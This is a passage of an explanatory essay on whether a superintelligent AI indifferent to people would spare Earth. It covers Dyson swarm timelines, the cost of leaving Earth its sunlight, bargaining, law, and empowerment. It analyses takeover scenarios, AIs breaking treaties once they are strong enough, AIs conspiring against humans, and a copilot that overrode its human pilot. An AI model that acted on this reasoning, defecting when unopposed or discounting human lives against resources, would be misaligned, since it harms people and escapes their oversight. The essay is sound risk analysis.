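A square kilometre of collectors provides enough energy to lift about 33 kilograms of material off Mercury each second. Over five years, that is enough to build about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. These power the next round of mining, which again multiplies the area by about 670. After six rounds, or thirty years, there are enough collectors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's more careful calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of Mercury mined in the last four years.

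Earth would therefore get nearly all its usual sunlight for more than 25 years, and then lose it quickly. How much it would lose depends on how often the collectors shade one another. If they moved in random orbits, a swarm with total area A at distance R from the sun would capture a fraction 1 − e^(−A/4πR²) of the light, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). With just enough mirror area to cover a sphere of that radius, the swarm would capture 63 percent of the light, and Earth would keep 37 percent of its sunlight on average. To capture 99 percent, the AI would need 4.6 times as much mirror area. It could get this from the same material by making the mirrors thinner, since Armstrong and Sandberg think that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, on a frame of stiffer struts, would be enough.

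Unless the AI stores the energy or beams it elsewhere, the swarm of collectors has to radiate as much as it absorbs, mostly as infrared. Earth could then receive about as much energy as it does now, but in a form that plants can't use. The ground temperature is hard to predict because the atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared high up. Without photosynthesis, people would lose their food supply however warm the ground was.

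### How much of this could anyone build?

The figures for sunlight, ocean heat and waste heat come from measurements and ordinary physics. No known law rules out the swarm, but Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable depends on factories that can mine, refine and build in space with no human help, and then build more factories. They assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task that people can perform, and reproduce anything that nature does. For a superintelligence, these assumptions are reasonable but unproven.

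Other estimates are much slower. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for signs of such structures around other stars, suggests that building one would probably take much longer than a thousand years, and mentions cathedrals and the Great Wall of China for scale. These are poor comparisons for a project whose workforce multiplies. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a more modest plan, in which 5.5 billion satellites built on Mars would match humanity's 2019 power use, about five parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output, within fifty years of starting.

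The disagreement is mainly about how quickly the machines could multiply. Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply a doubling about every seven months. Doubling every year would take 55 years, and doubling every six years would take 330. If the factories were a hundred times less productive than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the collector area would still grow about sevenfold every five years, and the swarm would be complete in roughly a century. The result is therefore fairly robust as long as each collector supplies many times the energy needed to build its replacement.

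Preventing collisions within the swarm may be as difficult as building it. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an article on research by the astronomer Brian Lacki, explains that collectors can surround the Sun in every direction only if their orbits cross, and that collectors on crossing orbits can collide at close to orbital speed. Only a limited number of belts can fit without crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg think the collectors could avoid collisions with small course corrections, for which they would have plenty of energy. A superintelligence could probably manage this, or else settle for a partial swarm.

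A partial swarm of solar collectors around the Sun might leave Earth habitable. But an AI that stopped there would leave most of the Sun's light unused, so we would still need a reason to expect it to stop.

### What would it cost to leave Earth its sunlight?

In *The Sun is big*, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky compares the sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. The calculation is correct for the light that lands on Earth, but the AI would have to give up more because of where the collectors are and how they move.

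Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth orbit faster than Earth does. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that this makes it hard to keep a gap in the swarm lined up with Earth. Each collector could instead fold up, or turn edge-on, whenever it crosses the line between the Sun and Earth. Alternatively, the swarm could have a permanent gap all the way round, in the plane of Earth's orbit, so that sunlight always reaches Earth through it. If the Sun were a point of light, folding would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its output and the permanent gap about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

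The Sun, however, is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and each place on Earth gets light from its whole disc. A hole just large enough for a point source would let light from only a tiny part of that disc reach each place, so Earth would get about one thirty-thousandth of its normal light. A swarm at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 860,000 kilometres across to avoid blocking any of Earth's sunlight. Most of the light passing through that hole would miss Earth.

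| Design | Share of the Sun's output given up if the Sun were a point | Share given up with the Sun's real width | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors fold as they cross the line to Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Permanent gap along Earth's orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

Folding is not very demanding, since a collector orbiting in Earth's plane would have to fold for about six and a half hours every 116 days. The AI could also recover most of the light that misses Earth by placing more collectors farther out, which would bring the cost back towards $77. The permanent gap is simpler but wastes much more, so an AI that cared even slightly about efficiency would probably avoid it.

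Stray infrared is a harder problem than the gap. If the rest of the swarm radiated equally in all directions, Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap and about the same amount of power again as infrared. By the earlier formula, this would heat Earth by about 70 °C. To limit the warming to one degree, the AI would have to keep 99 percent of that infrared away from Earth, for example by keeping its radiators edge-on to the planet. If Anyone Builds It mentions this problem and says it could probably be solved with some effort. Nobody has a detailed design, so we can't reliably estimate the resources a solution would require.

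The AI could also build outside Earth's orbit. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concludes that a sphere of solar panels could allow life on Earth to continue only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit. Even then it would warm Earth, because the panels would radiate heat inwards. Peters's example is a partial sphere 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, which would generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of a full sphere at that distance. The disadvantage is that covering the same share of a sphere takes thirty times as much area there as at Mercury's distance.

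If the AI left Earth alone, it would give up building material as well as sunlight. Earth contains about half of all the rock and metal in the four inner planets, a far larger share than it receives of the Sun's light. Once the swarm was complete, the AI would have enough energy to take Earth apart. With the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, lifting all of Earth's material into space would take about seven months. The value of that material would depend on what was scarce by then. The swarm needs only half of Mercury, and if the AI can use hydrogen and helium, the giant planets and the Sun have vastly more of both.

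*On Eating the Sun* goes further and argues that an advanced AI would turn most of the Sun itself into computers and fuel, because the Sun holds nearly all the mass within four light years. *If Anyone Builds It* also mentions lifting matter out of the Sun to fuse it in power plants. This technology is even more speculative than the swarm, but if it worked, leaving a gap in the swarm would no longer be enough, and the AI would have to give Earth a replacement for the Sun.

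### What would it cost to wait?

If Anyone Builds It adds that sparing Earth would take time, and that the delay would put some galaxies out of the AI's reach. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are continually moving beyond the range of any spacecraft we could send. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched now at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion bright galaxies, the farthest of them now 13 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens this range by about one light year. Since volume depends on the cube of the distance, the AI loses about 3 parts in 13 billion of the reachable volume each year, or roughly one galaxy.

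A galaxy like ours has about 250 billion stars, so the AI loses several thousand stars for every second it waits, while Earth receives half a billionth of one star's light. If an AI valued distant stars as much as nearby ones, a one-second delay would matter more to it than all the sunlight Earth will ever receive. Almost all of what it lost by sparing Earth would then come from the delay.

Being careful with Earth might not delay the AI much. If it kept the warming from its waste heat below one degree, it could still use about 84 times as much energy as people do today, which is about a hundredth of what it would have after thirteen doublings. If it could therefore send only a hundredth as much equipment to Mercury, it would need fewer than seven extra doublings there to catch up. That would take about four years at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace, or seven at one doubling a year. Both figures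 are probably too high, because their plan starts with a single square kilometre of panels, and an AI that was careful with Earth could easily send more than that.

How far the AI would go to save those years depends on what it wants. An AI that cares only about the next century, for example, has no use for distant galaxies. Rivals would give an AI another reason to hurry. *On Eating the Sun* suggests that a single AI, or a group that cooperated well, might avoid decisions that are hard to reverse, while competing AIs would each want more machines sooner to get ahead of the others. An AI might therefore boil the oceans to gain a few months on serious rivals, even if it would never have done so alone.

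How much the AI loses by waiting also depends on some very speculative engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes either carry antimatter fuel to slow themselves down or carry no rocket and rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them. They think nuclear fission could slow probes traveling at half the speed of light, but at that speed the number of galaxies within reach falls to 116 million. The AI would then lose even fewer galaxies for each year it waited.

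### Why a low price is not a reason

By most of these measures, a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing Earth. Tipler is right that it could get nearly everything it wanted elsewhere. But for an indifferent agent like the one in the region model, even a tiny loss is reason enough not to spare Earth. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house, which you could easily do but almost certainly don't.

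Yudkowsky uses Arnault's fortune to make the same limited point. With $170 billion, Arnault could easily spend $77 on any particular thing, but there are far more things he could spend $77 on than he has money for. His wealth alone is no reason to expect him to choose the one we have in mind. The analogy leaves open whether people could offer the AI something in return, and whether it might care about them a little. Either could give it a motive to spare Earth, and the motive would not have to be strong, because the AI would give up so little.

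If the AI did have such a motive, it could keep everyone alive with a small part of the sunlight Earth already receives, without needing the rest of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes perhaps a hundred times as much solar energy as the food contains, but even that is less than a thousandth of the total.

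## If humans and AIs both want resources, why is that not common ground?

Two parties can want the same thing and fight because of it. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant cites a pledge by King Francis I of France about his rival, the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both wanted Milan. He argued that the desire for happiness can't serve as a universal moral law just because everyone has it. His reason was that each person wants their own happiness, so people's wills have no single object in common, and any harmony between them is accidental.

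### Three ways to want Milan

"They both want Milan" could describe three different situations.

- Agreement: both kings want the same state of the world, for example that Charles should rule Milan.
- Rivalry: each king wants to rule Milan himself.
- Shared means: neither king cares about Milan for its own sake. Francis wants its taxes to pay for palaces, and Charles wants a road through it for his armies.

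The kings rank the possible futures alike only under agreement. Under rivalry, their utility functions are opposites, even though the same words describe both wishes. Francis assigns 1 to a future in which he rules Milan and 0 to one in which Charles rules it, and Charles assigns the reverse.

If people and a superintelligence both want energy, they share a means but not necessarily a goal. That leaves more room for a deal than a rivalry over the same goal would. If Charles wanted only a road through Milan, Francis could sell him the use of it and keep the taxes. But Milan would be in more danger, because Charles would lack a ruler's reason to keep the city standing and might knock down houses in the road's way. Similarly, a machine that wants seawater only as coolant has no reason to preserve the oceans.

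Humans and AIs that rely on the same resources can agree about particular events. If a machine's data centres are on Earth, both the machine and humans would want an approaching asteroid to miss. That agreement could end once the machine had moved its hardware into space.

### One dam, two users

Suppose a dam produces enough power to run either a town's hospital or a paperclip factory, but not both. The town and the AI that runs the factory can each claim the power or give it up. If both claim it, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning. Having the power is worth 1 to either side, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. The table gives the AI's expected payoff first and the town's second.

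| | Town claims | Town gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AI claims | 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| AI gives up | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The AI does better by claiming the power whatever the town does, and the town does better by claiming it whatever the AI does. So they fight and get 0.3 each, though tossing a coin for the power would have given each 0.5. The numbers would be the same if the AI wanted to breed orchids or prove theorems.

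The fight wastes 0.4 in total, which gives both sides a reason to bargain. How much the town can get depends on how well the AI would do without a bargain. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a fight and c the amount it would lose by fighting, even if it won. Fighting is worth p − c to the AI, so it will not accept less than that, and the town can keep at most 1 − p + c.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of the fight to the AI | Most the town can keep |
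|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 90 percent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 99 percent | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 0 |

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares what an AI that is indifferent to people expects to gain from cooperating with what it expects to gain from attacking. If nobody can build reliably safe AIs, he suggests building ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the rewards of cooperation and those of a successful attack.

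The last row of the table describes an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against all opposition. If the AI lacked that advantage, people might not need much strength, because they would be asking for little. If folding its collectors out of Earth's way loses the AI about 14 millionths of the Sun's output, it would gain from a war for all of that output only if p − c is above 99.9986 percent.

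An AI's willingness to bargain may not last, because the AI can wait until it is stronger. An AI with a 90 percent chance of winning a conflict might sincerely prefer a treaty, then break it when its chance reaches 100 percent. A bargain will last only if something still holds the AI to it after the balance of power has changed.

### Is cooperation a convergent goal too?

Self-interest might be common ground. Omohundro's drives include acquiring resources and preserving oneself, but trade and a good reputation also help with most goals. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist known for work on nanotechnology, makes this case in *Ethics for Machines*. He expects AIs to become self-interested once they help design their successors, because an AI that promotes its own ideas will have more influence on the next generation. But he thinks a self-interested AI might choose to be moral for its own good.

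Hall's evidence comes from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between small computer programs. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which cheating scores higher in the current round whatever the other player does. Programs that scored well had more copies in the next generation, and over time cooperative programs came to make up the population. Hall describes a "moral ladder" in which each successful strategy is slightly nicer than the ones around it. A strategy from high on the ladder gets "eaten alive" if it is put back among the early cheaters.

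The usual payoffs show why cooperation can win. Two cooperators get 3 each per round and two cheats get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose your partner will stop cooperating for good if you cheat once. Cheating then gives you 5 now and 1 in every later round, while cooperating gives you 3 every time. If the next round counts for δ times as much as this one, cooperation pays when

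δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

This threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 1 that a cheater gets per round after losing the partner's help. If an AI could get 2.8 per round without any help, the threshold would rise to about 0.91. If it could get 3, the threshold would be 1, and no amount of patience would make cooperation more rewarding than cheating.

Hall's argument therefore holds only if the AI has partners whose refusal would hurt it, and he describes such a world. He thinks a long planning horizon favours honesty when many other intelligent minds could discover cheating and retaliate. He also suggests that AIs could prove their good faith by publishing the source code of their utility functions. This might work very well among AIs. But people can't publish theirs, and an AI could keep every promise to other AIs while treating people badly, unless the other AIs objected.

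Mark Waser made a similar argument in 2008, when he called ethics an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), he argues that any intelligence with enough foresight will realise it can ignore others' interests only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He also reports that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied by asking what would happen if the AI were too powerful for the villagers to threaten.

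Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually win whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. Even if he is right, those minds needn't be human, since a superintelligence could design others itself. Waser also concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He wants designers to give AIs moral emotions that the AIs can't remove, including a rule that no AI will want to be without a peer. That rule would help preserve the balance of power his argument needs, but only if designers built it in.

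Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue against both Hall and Waser that trade lasts only while it brings in more than force would. Arbital adds a numerical test. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by expanding without regard for property or human welfare. Anyone who claims it would respect property anyway has to show how it could make more than 10⁵⁵ paperclips by doing so.

Trade also makes the result depend partly on someone else's choices. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would prefer direct control, because it wants its plans to succeed reliably. For example, a supplier with a 99 percent chance of delivering each year has only a 37 percent chance of delivering every year for a century. A superintelligence might keep such a supplier for a while, but it would have a reason to look for a replacement.

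### Comparative advantage, with the land included

Economists have reason to expect trade even between very unequal parties because, under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, works through an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
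|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its advantage is larger for buns. If they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

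In the textbook case, Freedonia can either trade with Sylvania or keep to itself. Suppose it could also take Sylvania's land, that the figures are for one week, and that Sylvania's fields support the people who do its 45 hours of work. If Freedonia drove them out and settled its own workers there, it would gain 45 hours of labour a week, whereas trading saves it one. A conquest that used up 2,288 hours of labour would match trade after a year.

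Better terms of trade would hardly change this. Even if Freedonia bargained for all six hours that the two countries save, it would still do better by taking the land. More generally, let y be the value to Freedonia of everything the Sylvanians make, and s the value of what they need to stay alive. No trade that leaves them alive can bring Freedonia more than y − s. Let Y be what Freedonia's own workers would produce on the same land after their upkeep, and K the cost of conquest, spread over the same period. Trade can be the better choice only if

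y − s > Y − K.

This can hold if conquest uses up a lot of resources, or if the Sylvanians produce more on their land, after feeding themselves, than their replacements would. A superintelligence would tend to remove both conditions as it improved, because better machines raise Y and better weapons lower K. Thompson's AI faced a similar comparison and chose to tax people instead of plundering them, because he assumed that people were worth more to it at work.

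Ricardo's example also fixes the number of workers in each country, while an AI can be copied. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work using one kilowatt-hour, and anyone can make more of these machines cheaply. Then nobody will pay a person much more than one kilowatt-hour for a day's work. A human body needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy from food each day, so people would starve on these wages even though they could still gain something from each hour they sold.

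Yudkowsky compares this to what happened to horses after cars arrived. Comparative advantage did not save them, because it isn't always profitable to feed a horse. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people still keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

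Horses are an imperfect comparison, however, because they never owned the fields they grazed in. People currently own Earth, and a person whose labour is worth nothing can still live on rent. Yudkowsky's other historical example is closer, because Native Americans did have land, and Europeans did not always find trading with them more profitable than taking it.

A similar gap weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, at least as an argument about trade. He says Arnault will pay $77 for your cookie only if he values it at more than $77 and can't buy one for less elsewhere. That is a good reason to doubt that people could sell a superintelligence anything worth Earth's sunlight. But Arnault also doesn't take your cookie by force, although he could afford to hire people to do it. One reason is that the state would stop him. Yudkowsky could leave the state out because his point was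 only about wealth, but the state matters a great deal to whether people could keep what they already own.

### Could law protect people from AIs that do not care about them?

In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks shared law matters more than shared values. He asks how you would choose a foreign country to retire to. You would mainly want low prices and a legal system that protected your property. You wouldn't need its people to share your values or to want what you have to sell. People living among vastly more capable robots would be in much the same position. Hanson argues that if the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world.

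*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a reason that doesn't depend on kindness for why the robots would go on enforcing that law for people who had nothing more to offer them. Law works because a large group commits in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, so whenever the strong attack the weak, a stronger group is ready to punish them. To rob a minority safely, you would have to win over a majority all at once, because anyone you approached could report you, and the risk would grow with each person you approached.

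A successful robbery would also set a precedent. Suppose 1,000 equally powerful AIs own 99 percent of everything, people own the other 1 percent, and 510 of the AIs agree to divide the people's share. Each conspirator becomes about 2 percent richer. If the robbery raises a conspirator's chance of later losing everything by more than about two percentage points, its expected loss is greater than its gain.

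Both reasons depend on no single agent being stronger than all the others combined, because an agent that strong already has a majority by itself. The essay adds that three AIs with half the world's power between them could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could. People don't need to be powerful themselves, as long as power is spread among many agents who all have reason to fear the end of the law.

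The boundary between humans and AIs is a weak point even then. If every AI expects the others to treat humans as a special case, joining in robbing them is less risky, and the precedent is less alarming because no other group is an equally obvious next target. The essay therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, along with trade and friendship across the boundary, so that nobody can easily tell who would take whose side. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly wants people and robots to live intermingled and keep the peace through the same institutions, though he accepts that people may have something to fear from robots.

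AIs might also need law less than people do. The notice for the lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, given at Oxford in 2024, traces the value of law to human limitations: people can't process much information, tend to favour their friends, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. If AIs could coordinate easily, they could also conspire against people more easily, especially if they were copies of the same model. Law would still be useful to them, because even well-informed agents with different goals could quarrel over resources. But they could settle those quarrels under rules that gave people no standing.

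In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals will by default be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They think a promise not to harm AIs needlessly would change little. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can make a long series of small deals that both would lose if they fought.

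In Hall's game, such rights raise the payoff from mutual cooperation. If that payoff rises from 3 to 4, the threshold for δ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so even a fairly impatient AI would keep the peace. This helps while both sides can hurt each other and people still have something to sell. But an AI that owns property can also invest it, and one that grows rich enough may no longer need human customers. Its payoff without cooperation would then rise towards 4, and the threshold would rise towards 1. These rights seem best suited to AIs of roughly human strength, and they might give the law time to become established among many AIs before any of them grows much stronger.

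### Restraint out of fear of someone else

People who couldn't threaten a superintelligence themselves might still be able to build another one that could. Soares sees this as another reason for the AI to kill them. Taking people apart seems easier to him than building all the AI's infrastructure to withstand whatever they might create next, or watching them closely enough to prevent it. One of his readers disagreed about the difficulty of watching them, estimating that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with a human body, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. If so, the AI could remove the danger without killing anyone. But an indifferent AI would still compare the guards with the least resource-intensive way of killing everyone, so it would need some further reason to choose the guards.

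Other AIs might supply one if they were strong enough to retaliate and had some use for people, but they might also do the opposite. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Moving a few days faster adds almost nothing to the total that AIs can eventually obtain, but it can give one of them a much larger share, and an AI at war may seize whatever is nearest. Whether powerful AIs have a settled peace therefore matters more than how many of them there are.

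The AI might also worry about parties it has never met. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record the states of people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens. This would be a kind of trade, and it would only require aliens who want the recordings enough to pay for them, but it wouldn't leave people living on Earth.

Christiano's most unusual suggestion is that people who care about surviving could create simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that has just won can't be certain that it isn't one of these. Suppose the reward for passing the test equals the Sun's whole output, and sparing Earth means giving up 14 millionths of that output. The AI should then spare Earth if it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 70,000 chance that it is being tested. If the reward were a hundredth as large, the chance would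 have to be more than about 1 in 700.

Unusually, this argument doesn't require humans to have any power when the AI makes its decision. The AI must take seriously the possibility that it is being tested, and think that the testers would reward kindness towards people. But it can also imagine testers who would reward making paperclips, and if it finds both kinds equally likely, their effects on its decision may cancel out. It might also find evidence that its world is real. Soares considers such test scenarios relatively implausible but does not rule them out. Another of his readers objected that people rely on helpful aliens when they have given up on solving the problem themselves.

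### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

All these replies try to give the AI a reason for restraint that comes from other parties. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, look for one in the structure of instrumental goals. They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts. But the baker has to buy cocoa first, and melting the oven on the way to the shop would ruin the plan. An instrumental goal therefore has an implicit condition that pursuing it must not spoil the other things the plan needs.

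The next example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools. Other chefs work there too, so it also makes sense to put the eggs back where they can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any dish. A chef whose only goal was to make one cake might seize them all, while one who wants the restaurant to succeed keeps them available to everyone.

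Wentworth and Lorell hope to generalise this. If some resources are useful for nearly every goal, an AI that avoided spoiling them would avoid interfering with most agents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI with no terminal goal, whose highest-level goals carry the same conditions as instrumental ones. Such an AI might be corrigible, meaning it would let people understand and correct its actions.

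One reader pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all work for the same restaurant. In terms of Kant's example, they agree. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be perfectly willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. The reader predicted that an AI built this way would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, with no reason to respect anyone else's goals. The reply was that the AI would build these things only in ways that did not interfere with other agents' plans, and would leave them easy for others to use.

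That reply describes an AI that shares, but usefulness alone doesn't explain why it would. A battery is just as useful to an agent that keeps it locked up. Two plans also can't both use the same joule, just as one egg can't go into both a cake and an omelette. The chefs can settle this by asking what is best for the restaurant, but an AI without a terminal goal needs some other rule to decide whose plan comes first.

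Another reader proposed that an AI could run an imaginary market with a price for everything from iron ore to the right to make noise, and that corrigibility would then mean respecting the property rights in this market. Under suitable assumptions, economists can describe an efficient use of scarce resources by a set of prices, but those prices depend on whose wants count and who owns what at the start. A paperclip maximiser could run an efficient market in which people owned nothing and sunlight went to the factory that made the most paperclips from it.

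The restraint in Wentworth and Lorell's proposal could survive a complete loss of human power, unlike restraint that depends on law or trade, because it would be part of how the AI chooses its plans. But nobody has worked out the design in detail, so it gives no reason to expect restraint from an AI with random goals. Even a working version might protect the wrong things. People need particular forms of matter and energy, such as breathable air at a tolerable temperature, and most goals don't require these. An AI that preserved whatever was useful for nearly every goal might conserve all the energy on Earth and still remove the oxygen because it corrodes metal.

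## Could the drives that AIs share with humans grow into human values?

Knowledge, allies, a safe place to sleep and a store of food all helped our ancestors raise children, and people now want these things whether or not they have children. If evolution could turn useful things into things people value, perhaps training could do the same for an AI, and a machine that needed knowledge and allies would come to care about them as people do.

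### How a means becomes an end

A means to a goal seems to become valued for itself when a learner can't see far enough ahead. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, estimates how far ahead a brain would have to look to plan for reproduction. The brain's fastest rhythms run at about 100 cycles a second, and he puts reproduction about 32 years after birth, or roughly 100 billion cycles. No brain could choose each movement by working out its effect on the number of descendants, so evolution produced brains that want nearer things, such as sweet food, company and answers to questions. The psychology paper *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that seeking information matters so much for long-term reward that it may have acquired a value of its own, and that boredom may be the unpleasant feeling that goes with activities that yield no information.

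The order in which learning and planning develop also matters. Arbital notes that our ancestors learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had brought rewards, for a very long time before they could plan by thinking about consequences. A creature that planned well from the start would not have needed to love knowledge for its own sake, because it could work out how useful each fact was. So an AI is most likely to acquire such ends if training rewards curious or sociable behaviour long before the AI can plan.

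### Cannell's case for a common core

Cannell thinks the overlap between human values and the convergent drives is very large. He bases this on empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 for how much an agent can influence its future:

empowerment = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions, S′ is the later state of the world, and I is the number of bits that S′ reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A walker on a grid who can stay put or take one step in any of four directions can reach five squares from the middle of a room but only three from a corner, so the walker's empowerment is 2.3 bits in the middle and 1.6 in the corner. Simulated agents that maximise approximations of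 this quantity move to the middle of rooms, use keys and escape from predators, although nobody rewards them for doing so.

Cannell argues that human drives for power, knowledge, status and even fun mostly come from empowerment. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the love and altruism that bind people to family and allies. He concludes that a safe AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, because it could maximise people's empowerment instead. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques tested a version of this in a simple grid world. Their assistant program wasn't given a second program's goal, but it opened a door for that program and, when it planned far enough ahead, moved out of its way. When it planned less far ahead, it kept the other program's options open by blocking its path to an area with fewer of them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term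 Human Power* (2025) continues this line of research, which began with AIs that empowered one person at a time.

Even if Cannell is right about human values, an AI that shared the drive for empowerment would have no reason to spare anyone. He says that an AI maximising only its own empowerment, meaning the options open to it, would be dangerous and indifferent to humans. A helpful AI would value the options open to humans, so the good outcome depends on designers making the AI value them.

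His readers doubted that even this would be enough. One couldn't say how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle, and suspected that an AI's concept of empowerment would be equally vague in unfamiliar situations. This reader also worried that an AI devoted to your empowerment would want you to accumulate resources and never spend them. Another described an experiment in which a copilot program helped people land a spacecraft in the game LunarLander. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a craft that has landed has fewer options.

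Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and the crew had years of work to do on the surface, landing would be the empowering choice. He also accepts that empowerment can stand in for only the long-term part of what people want. He would use learned human values for the rest, hence the "almost" in his title.

This concession may be larger than it looks, because the values that empowerment leaves out determine what people eventually do with their power. If two people save for thirty years, one to buy a boat and the other to build a hospital, empowerment explains the saving equally well in both cases, but not why their goals differ. Cannell expects these values to change the most as humans change, and thinks fixing them in place could be disastrous. His critic agreed that they might drift, but wanted the change to carry human values forward rather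 than delete them.

They also disagreed about whether the AI would alter people's minds to make them more powerful. Cannell thinks a superhuman AI would usually get better results by creating wealth itself. He still expects it to alter human minds eventually, and believes the changes would probably be in our long-term interest. But that assumes our interest consists of having more power, which is the point in dispute.

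### Land's case that the drives are enough

The philosopher Nick Land doesn't think a superintelligence needs any values beyond the drives. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his claim that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that nature has only produced terminal values by exaggerating instrumental ones, and that the drive towards greater intelligence is the most important.

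In *book review xenosystems*, Jessica Taylor says Land's best argument is probably a thought experiment in which Gandhi could take a pill that would vastly improve his thinking but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land says that refusing the pill means trusting something other than intelligence as a guide to doing right, and he thinks this position defeats itself. One reader answered that Gandhi could instead look for a way to become cleverer that was less likely to disturb his values, or first work out what it means to preserve them. Taylor would take the pill, but she doesn't think the argument rules out a paperclip maximiser, since a machine that had already thought a great deal might not change its goals after thinking a little more.

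The argument from history is weaker still. Even if every human value began as a means to something else, people may not value these things only as means now. Someone can love music for its own sake, whatever it once did for their ancestors. And if different means can become ends in different species, we should expect a wide variety of ends.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) defends Land with an argument about competition. An AI that wants paperclips has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that only wants more intelligence avoids these burdens, so it should win in the long run.

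The burdens of keeping an odd goal could be small. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an alien credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips could do everything its rival did until it was safe to start making them, and keeping a definition of "paperclip" in the meantime would take very little of its computing power. If serious rivals never disappeared, it might have to postpone the paperclips for ever, and Land's prediction about its behaviour would be right. Without rivals, its odd goal would not put it at a competitive disadvantage.

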